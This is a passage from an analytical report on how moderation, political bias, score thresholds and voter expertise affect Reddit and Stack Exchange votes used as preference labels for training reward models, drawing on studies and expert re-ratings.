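Removing a comment made its author less likely to break the rules in their next one. The researchers found no convincing evidence that removal made authors swear less, persuade more people or earn higher scores. Scores rose in the simple before-and-after comparison, but the researchers couldn't attribute the rise to removal using the stricter test, which covered only one comment before the removal and one after, and only people who kept posting. Authors whose comments moderators removed were somewhat more likely to leave the community,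 and nobody knows whether they would have written good answers if they had stayed.

More recent results for posts are more encouraging. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, reports a University of Florida analysis in which removal reduced later violations and raised the quality of what users posted. The results may differ because a post starts a discussion, while the r/changemyview study dealt with comments. Either way, moderators can influence the training data beyond the answers they remove, because some authors learn what will stay up and others stop writing.

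### Political bias in removals

Moderators could also remove comments because they disagree with them. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, looked for this in the removed comments of 1.2 million users. They estimated people's political leanings from their language and networks on Reddit, and found that moderators were more likely to remove comments that conflicted with their own politics. The data covered more than a hundred local subreddits and, according to Çıtak (2024) in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*, over 600 million comments.

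The researchers also compared users who had comments removed by moderators to similar users. After a removal, users posted less political content in the same subreddit. In a simulation, biased removals made the communities more politically uniform.

The abstract describes the bias as statistically significant but doesn't give its size, and Huang doesn't give it either in an interview with Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*. With this many comments, even a tiny difference could be statistically significant. Çıtak reports that users averaged 58 and moderators 62 on a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat). That gap is between the two groups' politics, so it doesn't measure bias in removals. Huang says that biased removal isn't limited to one side.

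Opposing comments may also break more rules. A conservative who argues in a mostly liberal subreddit may get angrier than someone who agrees with everyone there, and an unbiased moderator would then remove more of the conservative's comments. Experiments can rule this out by giving people comments that differ only in politics or rudeness. *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet*, in the magazine Nautilus, describes experiments in which people decided which comments to remove. Those who identified most strongly with a political cause removed almost 30% of the comments that opposed their views and about 16% of those that agreed. Real moderators may be less biased, since they have written rules to follow and colleagues who can overrule them.

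In SHP, r/changemyview is probably the subreddit most exposed to this bias, because people there often argue about politics. Srinivasan and colleagues say its moderators don't remove comments for their topic or opinion as long as the comments follow the rules, but the researchers didn't test this. r/askculinary has much less political discussion for political bias to affect.

### The same voters under strict and light moderation

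Moderators of r/science remove every comment that isn't about the science itself, according to Park, Seering and Bernstein. In 2016–17, 1.1% of the comments left up there violated the eight norms, compared with 14.5% in r/politics and 0.9% in r/AskHistorians, which Stanford singles out for its strict moderators.

Moderators don't account for all of these differences. Subreddits with more moderators per comment had fewer surviving violations, but so did those about hobbies and jobs, where people may have less to fight about. Communities also differ in how they treat rudeness. University of Colorado Boulder's *Code Reddit* (2025) describes a study of 20 popular news and politics subreddits and quotes Chris Vargo, one of the study's authors, as saying that some groups encourage incivility while others forbid it.

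Moderation can change the labels, as in this invented example. Someone asks why castles have spiral staircases and gets four answers: a joke, an unsourced claim, a witty answer and a plain one. There are 100 voters, and each upvotes only their favorite. In a strict forum, moderators remove the joke and the unsourced claim before anyone votes. The 40 people who would have chosen the joke pick the witty answer instead, and the 15 who would have chosen the unsourced claim pick the plain one.

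| Answer | Score with light moderation | Score with strict moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Joke about dizzy knights | 41 | Removed |
| Plain explanation with sources | 26 | 41 |
| Witty explanation with sources | 21 | 61 |
| Unsourced claim about sword arms | 16 | Removed |

With light moderation, the joke scores highest and the plain explanation beats the witty one, but when strict moderation removes the joke, the witty explanation beats the plain one. Voters have the same tastes in both forums, but where the joke stays up, it splits the votes of people who like humor. SHP's timing rule would keep the pair of sourced answers from only one of the forums, depending on which answer came first. Real voters can upvote several answers, so the effect would usually be weaker. If everyone upvoted every answer they liked, removing the joke wouldn't change the other scores.

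The strict forum's moderators protect readers from jokes by removing them, so its data also contain no example of a joke losing. A reward model trained only on that thread would learn to score wit above plainness, and might give the joke a high score too, despite the moderators' dislike of jokes.

### Quality control or a second electorate

Removal can make votes a better guide to helpfulness. When a moderator removes a joke, voters choose among real answers. Few people would want a reward model to learn from the slurs and pornographic links that moderators remove. Requiring answers to address the question also helps people who ask about science or history.

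Moderators are a much smaller group than voters. In r/changemyview, 43 moderators made all 22,788 removals between January 2015 and March 2018, in a community where more than 176,000 people had commented. A single removal takes an answer out of the data, while a downvote only lowers its score by a point. If moderators find personal stories tiresome and remove them, a dataset may contain few stories even though voters would have liked them.

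Removals probably have little direct effect on the vote data in most large subreddits. The removals in r/changemyview were about half a percent of its comments. In the 97 subreddits that Park, Seering and Bernstein studied, about 253 million comments stayed up in 2016–17, so the 2.8 million removed were roughly 1%. The effect could be much larger in strict forums, where moderators remove whole kinds of answer, but r/askhistorians, one such forum, supplies less than 1% of SHP's pairs.

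Interpreting removals as quality control makes the most sense when a rule concerns something an asker needs, such as an answer that stays on the subject, and the least sense in politics, where moderators' opinions can affect what they remove. Researchers could test this interpretation by having experts rate removed and surviving answers to the same questions without knowing which had been removed, but none of these studies did so.

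Developers could also save comments before moderators act and use the removed ones as the losing comments in preference pairs. A reward model could then learn that a community's moderators reject jokes, but it would also learn from the filter that removed "entrenched". Chandrasekharan and Gilbert acknowledge that using removed comments is controversial even for research. They left authors and subreddits out of their published data to protect privacy, so a developer using it couldn't tell which community's rules a comment had broken.

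## Studies of political forums: agreement rewarded, dissent voted down

Moderators remove only a small share of comments, so voters mostly decide what happens to unwelcome opinions. Reddit asks users not to "downvote an otherwise acceptable post because you do not personally like it", a rule quoted in *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online* (2021). By that standard, users should downvote only posts that break rules or belong in another subreddit. Only some users comply, according to the same paper. The paper also measures how contentious a post is by its share of upvotes, which works only if people downvote things they dispute.

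Reddit users admit to some favoritism when they vote. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed users on how likely they were to upvote various comments, and the average rating was 5.63 for comments that matched their own view and 4.93 for comments that opposed it. The researchers found no sign that a community's inclusiveness, diversity or moderation changed this gap. The gap is modest, but people may think they vote more fairly than they do.

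The survey asked about upvotes, and when two answers compete, a withheld upvote matters as much as a downvote. If ten people who would have upvoted an answer skip it because they dislike its politics, its score ends up ten points lower, just as if ten people who would otherwise not have voted had downvoted it.

### Opposing posts in a climate-skeptic forum

The clearest measurement comes from r/climateskeptics, a subreddit for people who doubt some or all of climate science. For *How do climate change skeptics engage with opposing views?*, Oswald and Bright (2021) collected more than 50,000 of its posts. One of the two researchers read a random sample of 3,000 and marked each post as skeptical or opposing. Opposing posts, which supported the scientific consensus or attacked skeptics, made up 9.4% of the sample.

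Since 92% of posts were links, the researchers estimated the stance of posts outside the hand-sorted sample from how people had used each website within it. A site's own politics would have been a poor guide, because members linked to *The Guardian* mostly to support skepticism.

| Opposing posts compared with skeptical ones | 3,000 posts sorted by hand | 50,502 posts sorted mainly by website |
|---|---|---|
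| Score | 68% lower | 71% lower |
| Number of comments | 100% higher | 77% higher |
| Earlier contributions by those who commented | 38% higher | 43% higher |

At that rate, an opposing post would score about 3 where a skeptical one would score 10. The opposing posts drew more comments than the others, so plenty of people had seen them, and their low scores weren't simply due to a lack of readers. The people who argued in those comments were also more experienced members than those who commented on skeptical posts.

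The forum's description invites debate, and its only explicit rule forbids disparaging the subreddit as a whole. Most opposing posts therefore seem to have followed the written rules, and members who voted them down for their opinions were ignoring Reddit's guidance.

Still, the scores can't show how many people did that. Oswald and Bright analyzed only net scores, so some of the difference could come from upvotes that members gave to skeptical posts and withheld from opposing ones. They also didn't rate the quality of the posts, and some of the opposing ones may have been taunts. But quality is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because the scientific evidence supported the opposing side.

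### Told to upvote what they disagree with

Members of r/unpopularopinion are supposed to upvote well-written unpopular opinions and downvote popular or badly written ones, and a bot repeats this instruction under every post. If people could easily set their own views aside when voting, they should do so here.

For *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), Eom, Hoang and Oei observed the community for three months and interviewed seven regular members and three moderators. All seven members said that popular opinions sometimes reached the front page. One admitted that he usually upvoted opinions he agreed with. Another said he followed the community's voting rule when he read a well-written opinion he disliked, but didn't downvote popular ones.

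A frequent commenter on r/unpopularopinion suggested that people upvote opinions they share but believe the rest of the world rejects. A survey of the subreddit found that 77% of its users were male, 71% were white and about 74% were under 25. An opinion that was popular with young white men but unpopular in society at large could therefore succeed there.

The problem gets worse when a post does well enough to appear on Reddit's general front page, because it then attracts votes from outsiders who have never heard of the rule. Moderators can't correct this because they can't see who voted or why.

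Ten interviews can't show how often members break the rule, and Eom and colleagues did not count votes for popular and unpopular opinions. But the study suggests that developers can't be sure what a vote means just because they chose subreddits with good instructions.

### Do downvotes silence people?

If people with minority views stop posting, their answers never reach a dataset. For *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had posted in subreddits about gun policy. Ten said downvotes got in the way of talking to the other side. They included both conservative and liberal supporters of gun rights, as well as liberals who wanted more gun control.

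They were partly concerned about karma. One gun-rights supporter said that dissenters lose more karma the longer an argument lasts, without persuading anybody. A low total can keep them out of other subreddits. Reddit also collapses a comment once its score falls to about −5, so readers have to click to see it.

Participants also complained about *brigading*, in which outsiders arrive in large numbers to vote a community's posts down. One gun-control supporter described this happening to a post in a subreddit that shared the poster's views. A low score then reflects the outsiders' opinions, and a researcher who attributed it to the community would infer the opposite of the community's actual views.

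Most participants said they were willing to talk to people they disagreed with, but they may have guessed that the researchers hoped to hear this. The sample also included only people who were still posting, so it left out anyone downvotes had driven away.

Records of what people do after a downvote suggest a different conclusion. *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of 17,525 users over 61 days by Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram. People with controversial opinions may both attract downvotes and post a lot, so simply comparing downvoted users with others would be misleading. The researchers instead used the fact that people pay most attention to a number's first digit. A fall in karma from 101 to 99 is more noticeable than one from 102 to 100, though both are two points.

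Users with the more noticeable loss posted more afterwards, apparently to win their karma back. They also kept commenting in the subreddits that had downvoted them. In a separate analysis, people whose intensely worded comments fell below zero tended to use milder language the next time they raised the topic.

An experiment with political discussion suggests the opposite. In *Inequalities in online discourse*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that participants who received more upvotes than downvotes were more likely to write the next day. This appears to be the experiment in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025), which had 520 Americans discuss 20 political issues in six private Reddit communities over four weeks. The researchers randomized conditions such as norms and incentives, but other participants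 cast the votes, so people who enjoyed the discussion may have both written better comments and come back more often.

The karma study is therefore the stronger evidence about what a downvote causes. But it covers more than 32,000 subreddits on every subject, and people may react differently to losing karma over a bad joke than over an opinion on gun control. The study makes widespread silencing unlikely, though it could still happen in political forums. If dissenters stay and soften their tone, downvotes still change the data, because later datasets will contain milder versions of their opinions.

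### Forums that hid the arrows

Some political subreddits hid the downvote arrow to try to stop people from voting down opinions. Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023), in *Upvotes?*, studied 155 million comments made in 55 political subreddits between 2010 and 2018. Moderators of nine of these subreddits had hidden one or both arrows, partly because members were using them to show what they liked instead of what belonged in the subreddit.

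Two people labeled 4,500 comments by the kind of argument they contained, and the researchers trained a language model to label the rest. The researchers then compared each of the nine subreddits, before and after the change, with a similar one that had kept its arrows. This helps separate the effect of the arrows from the effects of events, such as elections, that influenced both subreddits.

When moderators hid only the downvote button, comments contained more facts and structured arguments, and less of what the researchers call demagogic rhetoric, such as emotional or unsupported claims. In r/politics, the share of comments with factual or structured arguments rose from 47% to 49%. When they hid both vote buttons, discussion became more demagogic. In r/Conservative, the share of demagogic arguments was 13% when only the downvote button was hidden and 16% when both buttons were hidden.

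The exact percentages are not very reliable. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues put the share of unsupported arguments in r/politics while both voting arrows were visible at 11% in one comparison and 5.8% in another. Moderators also chose when to hide the arrows and may have made other changes at the same time, although the researchers accounted for several written rules.

Moderators could hide the downvote arrow only in web browsers, so people using the app could still downvote. *A pilot study conducted on r/politics on Reddit*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes, is about a trial that found no substantial benefit from hiding the downvote. One commenter points out that the change reached fewer than half of users. But a field experiment by Matias and colleagues, which Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite, found that hiding downvotes brought in more commenters who had not commented in political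 subreddits before.

These studies measured how people wrote and who took part, not how minority opinions scored. Hiding the downvote button might raise dissenters' scores, but their opponents could still upvote everyone else. Researchers could check this by comparing the scores of opposing comments before and after a forum hid the button.

### Present in the thread, behind in the score

Other research seems to contradict the idea that political forums shut out dissent. In *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit*, De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021) studied r/politics during the 2016 American presidential election. They identified 27,012 supporters of Donald Trump and 4,206 of Hillary Clinton from their activity in the candidates' subreddits, then examined 716,765 replies these users exchanged in r/politics.

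Half of the replies went to someone on the other side. If people had replied just as often but without regard to politics, about 45% would have. Clinton's supporters were especially likely to reply across sides, sending 72% of their replies to Trump's supporters. The researchers conclude that r/politics was not an echo chamber, a place where people mostly hear their own opinions repeated.

Among the commenters studied, Trump supporters outnumbered Clinton supporters by more than six to one, yet Clinton supporters' comments had much higher scores on average. The voters must therefore have included many other people, most of whom seem to have preferred Clinton's side. Counting the commenters on each side would have given the wrong idea of who was voting.

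The study did not compare comments of similar quality, so it doesn't prove that politics caused the difference in scores. However, the researchers themselves treated votes as a sign of agreement. They assigned anyone who had posted in both candidates' subreddits to the side that had given that person's comments higher scores. This affected about 3% of the users they identified.

Opposing views turn up even in extreme communities. In *Echo Chambers Exist! (But They're Full of Opposing Views)*, Bright, Marchal and colleagues (2020) analyzed about 280,000 contributions to Stormfront, a white nationalist forum outside Reddit that has a section for opponents. Members engaged with opposing arguments to undermine them, and doing so encouraged members to stay active. Similarly, people who commented on opposing posts in r/climateskeptics were about 21% more likely to comment again than those who commented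 on skeptical posts.

A thread can therefore be full of disagreement while one side collects nearly all the upvotes. Studies that count replies find debate, even though studies that compare scores find that voters favor one side. Preference pairs come from scores, so a developer who checks only that both sides appear in the data could miss that one side usually scores lower.

### What SHP's minimum score does to dissent

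Downvoted comments are rare on Reddit as a whole. In Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (2016), 5% of all comments had negative scores and another 5% had a score of zero. Voters downvoted 11% of comments that named a presidential candidate, but only 3% of those in subreddits devoted to one candidate. Members of these subreddits didn't necessarily tolerate criticism, since critics may have stayed away or moderators may have removed their comments first.

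SHP's minimum score of 2 probably excludes mostly comments that nobody voted on, but it also excludes the dissent that voters disliked most.

This can make a reward model more tolerant of dissent than the voters were. Suppose 100 dissenting answers each compete with an equally good answer that most voters agree with, and the agreeable answers all score at least 2. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores SHP's timing rule:

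| Result for the dissenting answer | Number of pairs | In SHP? |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 20 | Yes |
| Loses with a score of 2 or more | 30 | Yes |
| Loses with a score below 2 | 50 | No |

Agreeable answers win 80% of all the pairs, which would give them a bonus of ln(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.39. They win only 60% of the 50 pairs that SHP keeps, which lowers the bonus to ln(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41. The minimum score therefore removes more than two thirds of the bonus for agreement.

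The dissent that the model learns from is also unrepresentative. Dissenting answers that reach 2 points in front of a hostile audience are probably better argued or more polite than those that don't, though luck matters too, since an early downvote can keep a good comment's score low. If a community votes down all dissent on some subject, no pair contains any, so the model has no evidence from that community about how to rate it.

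### The subreddit where everyone disagrees

r/changemyview seems at first to make up for this, because its rules require direct replies to challenge the poster. Nearly every answer disagrees with the poster, so a reward model can't learn from pairs of these answers to prefer agreement.

But a reply can disagree with the poster and still agree with most voters. If a post argues that the minimum wage should rise slightly, one reply might say it should double and another that the government should abolish it. Both challenge the poster, so both follow the rules. If most voters are on the left, the first reply may get more votes even if the second has the better argument, and the label will then reflect the voters' politics.

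When both replies attack the opinion from the same side, the voters' politics has less influence on the label, which is then more likely to depend on evidence, clarity or tone. Researchers could therefore sort r/changemyview pairs by whether the two replies take the same side, and check whether the side that wins in mixed pairs is usually the one most members favor.

### Could politics affect an answer about cooking?

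Most of SHP's subreddits aren't about politics, but voters' political views could still affect some of the labels. Someone in r/askculinary might ask whether to replace a gas stove, and someone in r/legaladvice might ask how to evict a tenant. Voters may prefer the answer that fits their views on climate change or landlords, even if another answer gives better advice.

None of the studies above tests this. A good test would show voters in a non-political subreddit the same answer with a randomly chosen remark added. One version might say that an induction stove heats evenly and is better for the climate, and another that it heats evenly and is easier to clean. The cleaning remark is needed for comparison because voters might dislike any digression, as the annotators who penalized mentions of sustainability apparently did.

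If the climate remark raised scores in left-leaning subreddits and lowered them in right-leaning ones, politics would be the likely reason. Researchers would have to measure those leanings separately, for example by surveying members, because inferring them from votes would be circular.

Existing pairs could provide weaker evidence. Experts could rate the advice in each answer with any political remarks deleted and the scores hidden. If answers with equally good advice won more often when the deleted remark matched the community's politics, political taste probably affected the labels. However, people who make such remarks may also write differently in other ways.

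Even a small effect could matter over many pairs. If a political remark raised an answer's win rate from 50% to 52%, a reward model would learn a bonus of ln(0.52 / 0.48), or 0.08. That is slightly more than the 0.06 that Reddit's voters seem to give for a joke.

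## Expert re-ratings: upvoted answers on health, law and science

Many people who vote on legal or medical answers lack the training to tell whether an answer is right. Researchers can check voters' choices by asking lawyers, doctors or scientists to judge the same answers. In the most direct design, an expert reads two answers to one question and picks the better one without knowing which scored higher. An expert who guessed would agree with the voters half the time, so agreement well above 50% would show that voters tend to favor better answers.

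Researchers have to hide the vote scores from experts, who might follow them as voters do. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes an earlier study in which users, once an asker had accepted an answer, voted for it over alternatives that had previously scored as well or better. Information about the author can also sway experts, so a good test hides names and credentials too. In a study by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, experts rated AI-written answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source.

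### Experts and voters on r/explainlikeimfive

Very few studies meet these conditions. The closest is *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), for which Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 experts in seven fields. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and some experience working in it. The questions came from r/AskHistorians and r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. For 65 questions, the experts compared a highly upvoted answer with one that had fewer upvotes, labeled only A and B. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and explained their choices in writing.

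| Field | Experts | Pairs | Chose the answer with more upvotes | Agreement between experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 5 | 80% | 0.65 |
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 76.7% | 0.52 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 70% | |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 60% | |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Technology | 1 | 10 | 40% | |
| Average of the fields | | | 62.4% | |

Kappa is 0 when experts agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If both answers are equally likely to be chosen, a kappa of 0.5 means two experts make the same choice 75% of the time. The figures in the table also cover comparisons with machine-written answers, on which the experts agreed less.

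The experts agreed with the voters 62.4% of the time, but the sample was only 65 pairs. With that many pairs, guessing would give a result between about 38% and 62% in 95 out of 100 studies, so 62.4% is barely outside that range. The fields are even harder to compare, because the gap between chemistry and technology is only three answers.

Experts' own disagreements also limit how high the number could go. Xu and colleagues estimate that two experts choose the same answer 80% of the time. Suppose that one answer is always better, and that each expert picks it with probability q and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 80% when q is about 0.89. Even perfect votes would match an expert only 89% of the time. If votes pick the better answer with probability v, they match an expert with probability:

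v × q + (1 − v) × (1 − q)

This equals 62.4% when v is about 0.66, so allowing for the experts' mistakes improves the voters' record by only about 4 points.

Still, votes that match expert preferences 62.4% of the time could be useful for training a reward model. If the model could recognize the answers that experts prefer, fitting it to the votes would make it score those answers higher by ln(0.624 / 0.376), about 0.5.

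A reward model could learn only to prefer long answers and still look as if it had learned to recognize good ones. Picking the longer answer matched the experts' choices 68% of the time, more often than picking the one with more upvotes. The comparison is loose, because the figure for length also covers pairs in which a machine wrote one of the answers.

### Popular code with security holes

Voters did badly in a much larger test, on programming. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code. They checked each piece of code against a list of known mistakes, such as using broken encryption or accepting any website certificate, which lets an impostor pose as the real site. They discussed doubtful cases until they agreed.

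| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 785 | 644 |
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Average views | 18,713 | 36,508 |
| Points per 1,000 views (calculated) | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The insecure answers had almost twice as many views, which explains some of the difference in scores, but they also earned more points per view. Askers were no better than voters at spotting insecure answers, since 239 of the 536 accepted answers in the sample were insecure.

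The researchers compared average scores across different questions rather than competing answers to the same question. If questions about certificates attract both insecure code and readers who upvote readily, insecure answers will have higher average scores even if voters prefer the secure answer when a question has both. Security standards also change, so some of the code may have been acceptable when people voted for it. The sample contains only code that appeared on the site more than once, which tends to get more views than other code.

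Programmers most likely upvoted the insecure code because it worked. A programmer whose app can't connect to a server can paste in code that turns off the certificate check. The error message disappears and the programmer upvotes the answer, seeing no problem until somebody attacks the app.

Security warnings don't seem to deter voters. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) found that insecure answers with a warning had significantly higher scores than those without one. Voters may have appreciated the warning, or popular answers may have attracted more people who pointed out the danger.

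### Health and law: only the popular answers

Most studies of health advice can't show whether votes identify better answers, because they don't compare popular answers with unpopular ones. In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), three dermatologists graded the most upvoted diagnosis in each of 300 threads from r/SkinCareAddiction and r/DermatologyQuestions. On five-point scales, the diagnoses averaged 3.28 for accuracy and 2.33 for being misleading or dangerous. In 31% of the threads, the top comment gave a diagnosis that none of the dermatologists had made.

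The voters did well if the other diagnoses in those threads would have averaged 2.5 for accuracy, but if the average would have been 3.5, readers would have been better off picking a comment at random. The dermatologists also saw the top comment while making their own diagnoses, which may have led them to agree with it more often.

Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, asked eight doctors and nine other people to assess 25 threads, nine of them from Reddit, about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox. Of the 78 complete assessments, 63 fell in the better half of the scale. But the assessors rated whole threads, and a thread can contain excellent advice near the bottom even when its most upvoted post is wrong. They also read the threads on the live websites, so they could see the votes.

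Other studies compare Reddit answers with a chatbot's. Skepchick (2023) describes one in which health professionals compared ChatGPT's and verified physicians' replies to 195 r/AskDocs posts, and preferred ChatGPT's by about four to one. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* had four medical practitioners rate answers to 50 r/AskDocs questions from 2025, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the physician whose reply had the most upvotes. Xu's experts also chose between highly upvoted answers and ones written by GPT-3, an early language model. They preferred GPT-3's 90% of the time in law and economics, but only 24% in history.

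These comparisons show that experts sometimes prefer a machine's answer to a popular human one, but not whether the popular answer was better than the others in its thread.

There is even less evidence on law. *Pitfalls of crowdsourced legal services from social media platforms* (Daniele, 2023) summarizes a study by the legal scholar Matthew Dylag of nine subreddits where people discussed legal problems in Ontario. Dylag found that the advice was "overwhelmingly below" the standard of a licensed lawyer or paralegal and that comments often contradicted one another. Yet his *Crowdsourcing Justice* (2024) concludes that such advice may be appropriate in some contexts, partly because many people can't afford a lawyer. Neither conclusion shows whether the better comments scored higher. The only direct comparison with votes in law comes from Xu's single legal expert, who agreed with the voters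 on six pairs out of ten.

*Quality Assessment of Hypertension Treatment–Related Information on WeChat* rated articles on the Chinese app WeChat with DISCERN, a standard questionnaire for judging health information. It found no significant correlation between an article's rating and its number of likes. Unlike voters on Reddit and Stack Exchange, however, these readers weren't choosing between answers to the same question and couldn't downvote.

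### Why readers miss mistakes

An answer loses votes for a mistake only if readers notice it. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of their experts' explanations with 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Experts were also twice as likely to base their choice on completeness. Crowdworkers more often preferred answers that were short or specific, which anyone can judge without knowing the subject. The two groups had read different answers, which may explain part of the difference.

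People who want to judge accuracy may still be unable to. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), annotators, mostly computer science students, compared answers to r/explainlikeimfive questions. They could use Wikipedia, but said experts would be better judges of whether the answers were correct. They spent about two minutes on each pair, a small fraction of the time Xu's experts took.

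Readers who can't check the facts may rely on how an answer sounds. Shekar and colleagues had four physicians sort AI-written medical answers by accuracy, then showed some of them to 96 members of the public alongside answers by doctors. The participants, who didn't know who had written each answer, found the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. In a separate experiment, people rated their understanding of the inaccurate answers 4.56 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for the doctors' answers. The answers didn't differ significantly in length or in a standard measure of readability, so people were probably responding to something else, such as how smoothly the sentences ran.

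Confident answers can also mislead readers. Reddit's voters tend to favor unqualified answers, but careful experts often have to qualify theirs. One lawyer's reply in *Objection Overruled!* (2024), about a traffic dispute, begins with the lawyer's assumptions and ends by telling the asker to consult a solicitor. Members of the public in that study favored a language model's legal advice over the lawyers'. That doesn't prove they chose worse advice, but the caution that makes a lawyer's answer safer may also make it less appealing.

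In *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction*, a study of online mental health communities, 9.2% of emotionally supportive statements contained misinformation, compared with 56.6% of statements offering factual knowledge. Supportive comments may be false less often because they make fewer factual claims, but they may outscore comments with information the asker needs.

Readers do catch some errors. *But it sounded confident*, a 2026 study, asked 115 people whether a chatbot's medical advice was accurate. For chest pain, 79% rated one piece of accurate advice as accurate, compared with 27% for the inaccurate advice. For a rash, the figures were 65% and 22%. If people upvoted whatever they believed to be accurate, the accurate advice would get far more upvotes in both cases. But Reddit voters, unlike these participants, aren't asked to think about accuracy.

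### Answers that readers can judge

Voters should do better when ordinary experience is enough to judge an answer. *AdvisorQA* (2024) treats upvotes as a reasonable proxy for helpfulness in everyday advice, after checking them against the judgments of ten non-expert crowdworkers. In one of its examples, about someone who sleeps through alarms, the top reply received 68 upvotes for offering two methods that its author had tried, while "Just get up" received no upvotes.

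It also helps if readers can try the advice, as they can with a recipe. But someone who upvotes a bread tip while reading the thread hasn't baked the loaf yet, and few people are likely to come back later to change their vote. Trying an answer also reveals only the faults that appear at once, as with the insecure code.

Strict moderation may also help. Experts in history agreed with the voters more often than experts in any other field, and Stanford exempts r/askhistorians from its warning about factuality. Because the moderators are so strict, the experts were probably choosing between two decent answers, which should make agreement harder to reach. But the result comes from only five questions, and having three experts judge the same five pairs doesn't make up for the small number of questions.

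### When experts disagree

Expert ratings aren't definitive either. The three dermatologists all gave the same diagnosis in only 52.3% of the threads, probably in part because of poor photographs and missing medical histories. They recommended an in-person visit to a specialist in 88.6% of their assessments. Live Science reports a similar problem in r/STD, where researchers often couldn't reach a definite diagnosis from a post. In such cases, "see a doctor" may be the best answer, even if voters find it dull.

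Doctors can rate a health thread worse than lay people do, or better. Cole and colleagues used a scale from 5 for the best threads to 25 for the worst. Four doctors gave a Reddit thread called "Is this chickenpox? Help!!" an average of 18, while three parents gave it an average of 12.3. For a thread about the chickenpox vaccine, the same doctors averaged 9.8 and the same parents 12.7. The individual doctors' scores for the first thread ranged from 13 to 23.

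Xu and colleagues argue that many disagreements come from valuing different qualities rather than from mistakes. One biologist may prefer the more complete answer and another the clearer one. They recommend rating such qualities separately and doubt that a single overall judgment means much. By that argument, experts would still disagree with each other even if everyone knew all the facts, and the 0.66 calculated above is only a rough guide because it assumes that one answer is always better.

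Accuracy is also only part of what makes an answer helpful. Both the experts and the crowdworkers chose answers for ease of understanding more often than for any other reason. An expert may overestimate how much a beginner can follow, and r/explainlikeimfive is meant for beginners. If voters there choose a simple account of inflation over a thorough one, they may know better than an economist what the asker could use. In a fairer test, experts would check the facts, and people new to the subject would say what they had understood.

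### Badges beside names

Some subreddits help voters by tagging people who have relevant qualifications. In r/AskDocs, people send proof of their credentials to the moderators, who can then tag them as physicians. In r/medical_advice, they upload a photo of their work badge next to their handwritten username, according to *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). About 12% of the comments there came from people tagged as medical professionals. Nurses wrote more than half of those, physicians 20% and students 12%, so the tag covers very different levels of training.

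A poster's credentials do say something about accuracy. *Evaluating the quality of social media content*, a 2026 study of posts about liver disease, gave health professionals' posts 78% of the possible points for accuracy and lay people's posts 55%. Posts by practitioners of alternative medicine got 51%, so a badge showing credentials helps only if moderators are careful about which qualifications they accept.

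A badge can also reward a good record instead of a degree. Vice reports that the moderators of r/legaladvice, some of whom work in law enforcement, recognize "quality contributors" who have long given good answers. The legal scholar Deborah Rhode, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Inside the Reddit Forum Where Panicked People Ask Strangers For Legal Help*, says experience in a narrow area often matters more than a law degree. But general popularity is a poor substitute for that experience. Fischer and colleagues found that 26 of 72 security answers by Stack Overflow users with at least 20,000 reputation points were insecure.

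None of these studies tests whether badges lead voters to better answers. Researchers could test this by showing people the same pairs of answers with and without badges, then checking which votes agree more often with experts who can't see the badges.

Even if badges improve the votes, they could mislead a reward model. Suppose a physician replies "Go to the emergency room now", someone without a badge writes three careful paragraphs about possible causes, and voters sensibly trust the physician. A reward model trained only on the text would learn to score a curt order above an explanation, and might reward the same order in answer to a question about a mild headache. Developers could instead include the badge in the training text, as Kumar and colleagues did with subreddit names. The model could then attribute part of the physician's score to the badge, and developers could score an assistant's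 answers without one.

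## Stack Exchange site records: reputation points and answer style

Stack Exchange displays a user's reputation beside every question and answer they post. Someone who wants more points has a reason to write the kinds of answers that earn them, so the reputation system can influence the answers in a dataset before anybody votes on them.

The network also publishes its records, which list votes in order, with dates but not voters' names. Researchers can use them to work out an answer's score and the number of rival answers just before each vote. The records don't show why anyone voted, and it is hard to separate the effects of an answer's quality and its position on the page, except where the site happened to change its rules.

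### What the points pay for

The table lists the main ways to gain and lose points. A bounty is a reward that a user offers from their own reputation to attract answers.

| Event | Change in reputation |
|---|---|
| Upvote on a question or answer | +10 for the author |
| Downvote on a question or answer | −2 for the author, and −1 for the voter if the post is an answer |
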